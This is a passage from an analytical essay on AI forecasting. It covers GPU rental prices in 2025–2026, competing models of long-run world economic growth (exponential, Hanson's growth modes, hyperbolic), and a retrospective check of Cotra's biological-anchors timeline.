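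October 2025: 3.6 × 10¹⁸ / 1.70 = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

March 2026: 3.6 × 10¹⁸ / 2.35 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

A rental dollar bought 28% less computing in March than in October. The percentage would be the same for programs that run below peak speed. Chips improving at 49% a year would need about ten months to make up for this fall. If rents had followed the trend in purchase prices, a rental dollar would instead have bought 18% more.

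Renters could offset some of the loss by switching to newer chips. A B200 trains models about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, according to an analysis that Narahari cites. In August 2026 its median on-demand price was 1.84 times as high ($6.22 against $3.38). Switching therefore gave renters 36% more computing per dollar, and B200 owners kept the rest of the improvement by charging more.

Over a longer period, the price-performance of rented computing still improved. In SemiAnalysis's data, an H100 rented for $6.62 an hour in late 2023, and a B200 rented for the same price in December 2026. The same rent bought 2.5 times as much training performance after a little over three years, an improvement of about 33% a year. Studies of purchase prices over long periods have found improvements of 26% to 41% a year. The comparison uses only two points, but rents were unusually high at both, so the effect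 of scarcity largely cancels out.

### Will more useful AI keep computing expensive?

One argument for expecting this shortage to last for years is that a chip is worth more to its user as the AI running on it improves. Suppose one H100 could run a system that did the work of a software engineer. An employer might pay $250,000 a year for that work, or $28.50 for every hour of the year, about ten times what H100 renters were paying in October 2026. Rival developers would then bid up the rent until it closed much of that gap.

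Revenue figures partly support this. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold in a year, while the computing available to a leading laboratory has grown only about threefold, so each unit of computing has to bring in more than three times as much money. A laboratory can do this by widening its profit margins or by using more of its chips to serve customers and fewer for research. But margins can't go above 100%, and a laboratory that stops training new models will soon fall behind. If revenue kept growing at that pace, chip owners could demand a larger share of it.

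Supply would also have to stay tight. The threefold yearly growth in computing is roughly the product of three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (production capacity taken from other products) = 3.0.

A shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits limits new factories until at least 2030. The 1.8-fold yearly growth from AI's rising share of manufacturing cannot last either. On this account, AI's share of one of the most advanced manufacturing processes will rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, and taking the rest would then add only 16% to AI's chip supply from that process. Without growth in AI's share, supply would grow 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7-fold a year.

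The weakest step is inferring what a developer can charge for AI from what it is worth. If two companies offer equally good AI engineers, customers will choose the cheaper one, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of running them. This was already happening in 2026. Developers charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply.

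Rents can keep rising while token prices fall only if chips produce tokens much faster. According to Parekh, B200 rents rose 48% after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. To earn the same revenue per dollar of rent, Anthropic would have needed 1.48 / 0.51, or 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour. Better software can provide such gains for a while. If software improves too slowly, developers have to accept lower margins or rent fewer chips.

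High rents also attract supply. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months at December's prices. That gives cloud companies a strong reason to buy more chips. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 (up 61%) and 23.3 million in 2027 (up 43%). These figures don't include any improvement in each chip.

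Those chips need data centres with enough power to run them. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, defend a forecast that the world will add 43 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, against an investor's guess of 25. Chips could become scarcer than data centre capacity if their forecast is right. If the lower figure is right, servers may sit in warehouses until power is available, and rents could stay high even as chip shipments rise.

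Forecasts of lasting scarcity have a poor record. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, and all five became cheaper after inflation. The comparison with computing is rough, because Ehrlich would have won in some other decades and chip factories are harder to expand than mines. The H100 is a closer comparison. Its average rent fell by more than half within two years of the 2023 shortage. Some people then expected rents to keep falling, but the decline ended within months.

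### Which price to use

For a forecast one or two years ahead, current rents matter more than the trend in chip prices. The forecaster should use the rent for the right chip, cluster size and contract length, and allow for a move of about 40% in either direction, because rents rose and fell by roughly that much within months in 2026. A laboratory that owns its chips or signed a five-year lease before the shortage is partly protected from such changes. In December, brokers told The Information that AI start-ups might have committed to more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

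For forecasts of ten years or more, the long-run trend in purchase prices is a better guide than current rents. A temporary shortage raises rents but doesn't change how fast chips improve, so extending 2026's rents in a straight line would be a mistake. A forecaster can still allow for a shortage when a developer wants to train a large system. If rents were then four times the cost of supply, as short-term rents were in 2026, the developer would be two doublings of price-performance behind the trend, or about three to five years. With five-year contracts at twice the cost of supply, the delay would be about two years.

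A permanent shortage of computing would matter more. A tenfold rise in rents relative to cost would cancel six to eight years of hardware progress. But rents would rise that far only if AI were already earning enormous sums. The developers earning that money could then afford to pay more for their next training run.

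## How fast the world economy has grown and three ways to project it

The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as the Associated Press reported in October. These rates are close to the average since 1900, but before 1800 the economy rarely sustained growth of even 0.5% a year. Extending the trend of the last century therefore gives steady growth, while extending that of the last ten thousand years can give growth of 30% a year within decades.

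### The record

The IMF assumes that oil will average about $96 a barrel in 2026, 41% more than in 2025, and that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March. It expects advanced economies as a group to grow 2.1% in 2026 and the United States 2.3%. Growth has also become more concentrated, with 32 countries accounting for 95% of it, down from 54 in the IMF's April count.

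The headline figure for world growth values each country's output at purchasing power parity, so a haircut counts for about as much in Delhi as in Zurich. This gives more weight to poorer countries, which have mostly grown faster. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also reports world growth at market exchange rates.

For longer periods, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) provides a series from one million BCE to 2019, in 1990 dollars. The table shows the average yearly growth his figures imply.

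| Period | Total output | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.004% | about 0% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.07% | about 0% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% | about 0% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.46% | 0.07% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.41% | 0.43% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
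| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

World output grew about 3.0% a year from 1900 to 2019 and 3.9% a year from 1950 to 2019. Roodman gives no output figure for 1900, so the 3.0% is based on the assumption that growth was steady between 1870 and 1913.

Until about 1800, the world economy grew almost entirely because there were more people. Between 5000 BCE and 1820, the population rose from 5 million to about a billion, while output per person rose from $404 to $712. Since 1950, rising output per person has contributed more than population growth. The fastest growth in the table came between 1950 and 1973, so world growth has not accelerated for half a century.

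World growth figures combine rich countries with poorer ones that are catching up. A poor country can grow very fast by adopting existing techniques, but only until it runs out of techniques to adopt. Economists therefore look separately at the frontier, the countries with the highest incomes and the most advanced technology. In the United States, output per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Davidson puts frontier growth at about 2% a year over the last 150 years.

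Growth in total output can slow even when output per person grows at a steady rate. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. With output per person growing 1.7% a year throughout, total growth would have fallen from about 4.6% to 2.4%, which is close to the IMF's current forecast for the US.

The steadiness is also partly specific to the United States. Roodman uses France to represent the frontier because its records go back so far. French output per person grew 1.1% a year between 1913 and 1950, 4.0% between 1950 and 1973, and 0.7% between 2000 and 2019.

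### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody measured the world's output in ancient times, so economists estimate it by multiplying a rough population figure by a rough figure for income per person. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took to be a subsistence income, and gets $1.6 billion. Income per person hardly changes for thousands of years, so over most of the series, changes in output mainly reflect changes in population.

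Maddison estimated income for only a few early dates, including the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population between those dates. This assumption probably fails for the Black Death, because historians think average incomes in Europe rose after it. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

The economist Brad De Long, whose 1998 series Hanson used, instead estimated incomes back to one million BCE from population growth. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied that relationship to earlier periods. Roodman doubts that a pattern from a time when people were escaping subsistence applies to a time when nearly everyone lived close to it. Between the years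 1 and 1000, Maddison's estimate of income per person falls from $467 to $453, while De Long's rises from $404 to $494.

De Long also added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods, which adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over that period. Roodman leaves this adjustment out because goods also improved before 1800 and he could not measure by how much.

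The population figures are no more reliable, and they mostly come from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Roodman uses it for 10,000 BCE to 1400, and the economist Michael Kremer used it for 10,000 BCE to 1900 in a 1993 paper on population and technology. Maddison also relied heavily on it for dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Agreement between these series is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

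McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that there were almost no data for Germany's population before the late Middle Ages, but gave figures for it anyway. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes them as insisting that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They also preferred a low world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the exponential curve they expected. Anyone who uses their data to find the shape of population growth is partly recovering the curve they assumed.

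Published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is largely because each author adjusted earlier estimates. A database that climate modellers use puts the uncertainty much higher, at ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

Errors of that size can determine whether population growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. On the standard figures, population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.064% a year from then to 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 75% higher than the atlas figure, growth instead slowed from 0.043% to 0.027% a year.

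### Steady exponential growth

The simplest projection is that output per person at the frontier keeps growing at its usual 1.7 to 2% a year, poorer countries gradually catch up, and population growth slows. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100. According to Roodman, the usual expectation is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, the economy would double every 28 years and be about six times its present size in 2100.

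Most economists seem to expect something similar. In a survey that Davidson discusses, experts forecast on average that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year up to 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. The questionnaire showed them data for 1900 to 2000 but nothing earlier, and did not ask about explosive growth. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey is good evidence of what economists assume, but it doesn't show that they had considered and rejected the alternatives.

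The best argument for this model is how well it fits growth at the frontier, where the data are good. Its main weakness is that economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain in theory why growth should be steady. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, points out that standard theories usually produce steady growth only if the benefits that spill over from one producer to others have exactly the right strength, which evidence from individual firms and industries does not support. Davidson adds that in many such models, a slightly different strength makes growth either accelerate without limit or fade to nothing. In Horii's alternative, the number of new goods introduced each year stays constant instead of growing exponentially.

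Another explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that population growth keeps income growth steady. Each improvement in technology takes more research than the last, but a growing population supplies more researchers. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that this explains the recent period. If so, income growth should slow as population growth slows. In the simplest version of the theory, if the number of researchers grew half as fast, income per person would eventually grow half as fast.

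Growth may not have been exponential even in the modern data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain, rises by a roughly constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows 1% in the first year but 0.5% a year once it reaches 200. They find this pattern across countries and periods, and find that assuming it improves long-term forecasts. If they are right, a projection that assumes a constant growth rate would be too optimistic, unless investment or education made up the difference.

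These theories leave plenty of room for slower growth. None of them gives a reason to expect 30% growth without some new cause.

### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson's model also uses exponential growth but allows for occasional jumps to a faster rate. In the 2000 version of the paper, Hanson fitted the model in two ways.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Became dominant | Doubling time, simple sum | Became dominant |
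|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | n/a | n/a | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

The simple version adds up four quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. Hanson could find no natural meaning for the 58-year mode, which seemed to be there only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. In his preferred version he dropped it and combined an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

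output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The larger a is, the sharper the transition. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. His estimate for the change to industry is 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farming.

Both versions fit the past with an average error below 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve Hanson could find, which reached infinity in 2004. But they have more numbers to adjust, so we would expect them to fit better.

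A stricter test uses only the data up to 1900 to predict the twentieth century. The simple version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in Hanson's data it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the shift to industry about 40 years too late.

If the next transition speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the new doubling time is 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in Hanson's preferred version and 0.05 to 4 years in the simple version. In one illustration, a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks starts to affect world growth noticeably in 2041. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

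The timing is much less certain. The preferred version assumes that each mode increases total output by a similar factor before the next begins, and it gives dates of 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson wrote. The dates become 2067 and 2075 if the calculation uses each mode's own growth instead, and adding the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode gives 2120. These dates rest on two or three past transitions.

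In Hanson's account, a new growth mode begins when a small part of the economy that has long grown much faster than the rest becomes large enough to raise overall growth. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Hanson thought it suggestive that computer hardware was doubling every one or two years. He also warned that fast-growing activities almost always slow down as the size of the economy around them begins to limit them. Rapid growth in computing therefore doesn't show that a new mode has begun.

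The hunting mode depends on very doubtful data. For about 750,000 BCE, Hanson used a published estimate of half a million people. Roodman checked the calculation behind it and found that 0.28 people per square kilometre over an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres gives 9.7 million. That is more than twice the standard figure for 10,000 BCE, about 740,000 years later.

Growth since 2000 also counts against the preferred version. In that version, industry overtakes the older modes in about 2020. When the two contribute equally, the economy should grow at the average of their rates, which is about 5.7% a year for doubling times of 909 and 6.3 years. Actual growth was 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019 and 3.5% in 2025, or 4.4% and 4.2% after adding 0.7 percentage points for De Long's quality adjustment. The simple version has been closer, because its industrial mode grows 4.7% a year.

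### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

In a hyperbolic model, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger. Let Y be output and let the growth rate be

g = s × Y^B,

where s and B are constants. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and the economy grows exponentially. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. If B is 0.5, the economy has to quadruple for the growth rate to double.

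Whenever B is above zero, the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. The easiest way to find the date is to follow Y^(−B), which falls to zero as Y becomes infinite. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

d(Y^(−B))/dt = −B × Y^(−B) × g = −B × s.

This is a constant, so Y^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero after Y^(−B) / (B × s) years. Since g = s × Y^B, that is the same as

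years left = 1 / (B × g).

With B = 0.5 and current growth of 3%, the time left is 1 / (0.5 × 0.03), or 67 years. At 30% growth, the time left would be 1 / (0.5 × 0.30), or about 7 years, so growth would reach 30% after 60 years. The table starts from 3% growth in each case.

| B | Years to infinite output | Years to 30% growth | Size of the economy at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 30 | 10 times today's |
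| 0.55 | 61 | 55 | 66 times |
| 0.5 | 67 | 60 | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 133 | 120 | 10,000 times |
| 0.05 | 667 | 600 | 10²⁰ times |

A large B is easier to rule out from recent history than a small one. World output grew 27-fold between 1913 and 2019. If B were 0.5, the growth rate would have risen fivefold over that period. If B were 0.05, it would have risen by less than a fifth, which is hard to detect among wars and recessions.

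Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot drew attention to the finite date in 1960. They fitted this kind of curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a day they evidently chose as a joke. That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

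Kremer's 1993 paper gives a reason why growth might have followed such a curve. Suppose that output depends on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × P^α, where α is less than 1.

Each extra worker then adds less than the last, because everyone has less land to work with. Kremer assumes people have more surviving children whenever income rises above subsistence, which pushes income back down. Population is therefore always as large as technology can support, and better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. He also assumes each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use it. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast, so the population growth rate is proportional to population, and B is 1. Kremer estimated B from a million years of population data and got values between 1.0 and 1.2.

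Kremer also compared five regions that had little contact with one another before 1500. Their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times, but population may not be the reason they matched. Davidson points out that Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did.

The same feedback can work through machines and skills as well as population. In an example of Roodman's, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment, it has two units of each. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. If each input then gains four units instead of one, it triples from two to six. Output therefore rises ninefold, to 36,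 compared with fourfold in the first generation.

### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve has no room for plagues and wars. Roodman's model, which he wrote in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, adds random shocks:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + shock.

The δ term allows for a slow loss of productive capacity. Each shock affects everything that follows. If a plague shrinks the economy, growth is slower afterwards, because a smaller economy invents less. Roodman ran the model thousands of times from 10,000 BCE to produce alternative histories. In one of the runs he plotted, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

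Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, half of the paths reach infinite output by 2047. Davidson reports that the same model gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065 for the first such year.

The median date of infinite output depends on which observations Roodman includes. It is 2047 if he uses one year in ten since 1950, and 2073 if he uses every year. With data back to one million BCE, it is 2041 or 2060. Raising or lowering the ancient figures to allow for their uncertainty moves it only to 2043 or 2050. But that check moves all the ancient figures in the same direction, so it does not cover errors that could make growth appear to speed up when it had slowed down.

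The model also gives a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁸ that output never becomes infinite. Like the model's other probabilities, this one assumes the equation is right and means little if it is wrong. When Roodman fitted the same equation to population alone, the median date for reaching infinity was 2175. When he fitted it to output per person, half the simulated histories reached infinity by about 6800 BCE.

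### Where the curve fails

A more serious problem is that the fitted equation does not match recent growth. The table compares actual growth in each period with the growth that Roodman's estimates of s, B and δ imply, given the size of the economy at the start of the period.

| Period | Growth from the fitted equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
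| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 2025 (using output in 2019) | 7.4% | 3.5% |

The equation predicts growth that is too slow for most of the industrial era and too fast today. Roodman found the same pattern with a formal test. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier observations to the fit. All the observations since 1990 are low relative to the model's predictions. Random shocks don't explain errors that run in one direction for decades, so the model leaves out something important.

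The dates of 2043 and 2047 depend on growth returning to the curve. The model uses only the size of the economy and treats the recent shortfall as bad luck. If we keep Roodman's B of 0.55 but start from the 3.1% growth the IMF expects in 2026, the formula gives 1 / (0.55 × 0.031), or 59 years until infinite output. This moves infinite output from 2047 to about 2085, and 30% growth from 2043 to about 2079. Even these later dates assume acceleration resumes immediately.

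### Was there one acceleration or many?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) doubts that growth followed a hyperbolic curve even before 1900. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel argues that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years. He also thinks Kremer's model overstates the role of new ideas, since farming societies grew largely by clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals.

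In the forum discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reported that fitting the growth equation to population data up to 1700 gave a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of about 1. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it is 1, because any positive value eventually leads to infinite output. The data before 1700 don't settle that question, since the interval includes zero, the value that corresponds to exponential growth.

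The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the same discussion. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too poor to use, but pointed out that growth kept rising from 1500, when the data are better. A model with three exponential modes fits that period badly, even though it has more adjustable parameters. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same rise. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave population a one-time boost at the start of the period.

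Archaeological evidence has not settled the argument. Garfinkel examined population estimates from radiocarbon dates, which show spurts of growth in different regions at different times, often around when intensive farming began. Roodman found this the most interesting part of the critique and agreed that acceleration may come in episodes. Christiano doubted that the method works when people are changing how they live, and Garfinkel saw about a one in three chance that the data are almost useless for this question. Holden Karnofsky still considers accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes.

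These accounts differ in how much acceleration to expect by default. Under a hyperbolic trend, growth normally speeds up as the economy gets bigger. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition, another one would need its own cause. Hanson's episodes fall in between, but they can also imply extreme growth. Roodman notes that if one new mode doubled the economy every few weeks, the same reasoning would imply that another mode would soon follow and double it in seconds.

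### Why the acceleration stopped

The best explanation for steady growth since the late nineteenth century is that people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Before then, greater output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas and still more output, in the feedback loop Kremer describes. Davidson dates the change in the leading economies to about 1880. Since then, more output has made people richer and better educated but not more numerous, which removes one part of that loop. Capital and technology still grow with output, but on realistic assumptions they are not enough by themselves to make growth accelerate, because new ideas become harder to find.

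This explanation fits the timing fairly well. Frontier growth levelled off soon after birth rates began to fall in rich countries. World population growth peaked later, in 1968, during the fastest period of growth in world output. The explanation also makes the hyperbolic curve's recent failure weaker evidence against its account of earlier history, because the curve assumes a link between output and population that no longer holds. For the same reason, we shouldn't extend the curve to 2043 without some reason to think that the link will return or that something will replace it.

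Roodman does not expect infinite output either. Inventions take time to spread, and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When he added natural resources to one simulation, output shot up, used up the resources and collapsed to almost nothing. The simulation left out how people might respond, such as by switching to other resources in time. He takes the infinities as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either surge or collapse.

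Steady growth is the best starting point for projecting the next decade or two because it has by far the best data behind it. Davidson would give the longer history more weight for later dates, which seems reasonable, since 150 years of steady growth cannot show that growth will never speed up again. But the case for another acceleration depends less on the historical growth curve than on finding an input that, like population before 1880, grows when output grows and also produces new ideas. AI that could do research is the leading candidate.

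## From computing prices to a forecast date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" turns the price of computing into a date for transformative AI. She estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, then looks for the year in which a developer could afford them. What a developer can afford depends on three things that grow over time:

effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run × algorithmic gain.

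### How much computing training might take

Cotra treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough to produce general intelligence, and asks how much computing it took to "train" one. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she uses six hypotheses, or anchors. Epoch AI reports her median estimate for each anchor and the weight she assigns to it.

| Anchor | FLOP required (median) | Weight |
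|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | n/a | 10% |

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a network that computes as fast as the brain but has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

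The neural network anchors assume a network that performs as many computations per second as the brain and has the same ratio of parameters to computing speed as existing networks. They differ in their horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. Guessing the next word gives feedback within a second, while a business plan may take months to succeed or fail. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one from there to 12 days, and the long one from there to 32 years.

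The middle of Cotra's distribution is close to the medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so she was asking when a developer could afford about 300 billion times as much computation.

### When that much becomes affordable

Cotra assumed that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and that the largest training run would cost $1 billion. Multiplying the two gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From then on, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two. Over ten years hardware doubles four times and spending five times, so in 2035 the largest run is

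4 × 10²⁶ × 2⁴ × 2⁵ = 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

She worked backwards from 2040 to get the spending rate. The big technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow much more, so she thought one of them might by then spend $100 billion on the final run of a transformative project. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings of about 2.3 years each. She rounds this to two years in her model, although Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives her figure as 2.5 years.

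Spending can't double every two years for ever. Cotra capped it at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and assumed that this economy would grow 3% a year. If US output in 2025 was about $25 trillion in 2020 dollars, the cap starts at $250 billion. In billions of dollars, spending reaches the cap after t years, where

2^(t/2) = 250 × 1.03^t,

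t = ln 250 / (½ ln 2 − ln 1.03) = 5.52 / 0.317 = 17.4 years.

Spending therefore reaches the cap in 2042, when the largest run costs about $420 billion. Until then, the physical computing a developer can afford grows 87% a year. After that, spending grows only as fast as GDP, and affordable computing grows 36% a year. Improvements in hardware price-performance account for less than half of the growth before 2042 and about 90% of it afterwards.

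Algorithmic progress brings the date forward. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the FLOP required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Suppose the halving time is 2.5 years and the gains start in 2025. The gap between 4 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 26.2 doublings. By the time spending reaches its cap, it has contributed 8.7 of these, and hardware and algorithms have contributed 7.0 each. Hardware and algorithms take another four years to contribute the remaining 3.5, so the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in 2047.

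Her full model gives a slightly later date than the simple calculation, probably because it slows the growth of spending before the cap and limits how much algorithms can improve in total. It puts the probability that the computing for transformative AI is affordable at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded her median to 2050.

### How far the hardware trend moves the date

The table shows the simple calculation repeated with different hardware doubling times, keeping Cotra's other inputs the same. The later dates in the table are too early because the calculation doesn't limit algorithmic progress.

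| Hardware doubling time | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (AI chips since 2023) | 2037 | 2043 | 2051 |
| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 2039 | 2047 | 2057 |
| 4.1 years (superforecasters) | 2041 | 2052 | 2064 |
| No improvement after 2025 | 2048 | 2066 | 2085 |

The fastest measured trend and a very slow one give forecast dates four years apart for the short horizon, nine for the medium and 13 for the long. The gap is smallest for the short horizon because a developer reaches it while spending is still growing quickly. Most of the 13 years for the long horizon come after spending reaches its cap, when little besides price-performance is growing.

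Faster spending growth brings the forecast date forward only if the computing requirement is low enough, or algorithms improve fast enough, for a developer to meet the requirement before spending reaches the cap. If spending tripled every year from 2025, it would reach the cap of 1% of GDP in 2030 instead of 2042, but the medium-horizon date would still be 2047, because spending would be at the cap by then on either path.

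### What Cotra got right and wrong

Cotra's estimate of physical computing in 2025, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was close to the figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4.

Her errors on price-performance and spending seem to have cancelled out. An H100 running at half its peak speed, a realistic rate for training, delivered about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of rent in October 2025, 2.6 times what she had assumed. At that price, Grok 4's training would have cost about $480 million, roughly half her figure of $1 billion.

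In 2022 she raised her hardware figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, big companies paid a third to a half of the listed rent, and developers were using half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. That was more than a renter got in 2025, but less than the result of dividing a chip's lifetime output by its purchase price. An H100 that cost $30,000 and ran at peak speed for five years would give about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The rental and purchase measures differ by a factor of five, which moves the forecast by less than two years while spending is still growing.

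The forecast's serious mistake was in its assumptions about algorithms. The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He used John Crox's 2025 scorecard, in which Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
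| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 3.6-fold figure is too high for Cotra's forecast from 2025 onwards, where her inputs multiply to only 2.3- to 2.6-fold. It fits the years before 2025 better, when she expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $20 million to $1 billion. Crox's data also include the growing length of training runs, which she left out.

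Cotra based her algorithmic estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's measurement of how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, but nobody can yet test whether a method reduces the computing needed for transformative AI. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. According to Alexander, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the ways to reduce computing.

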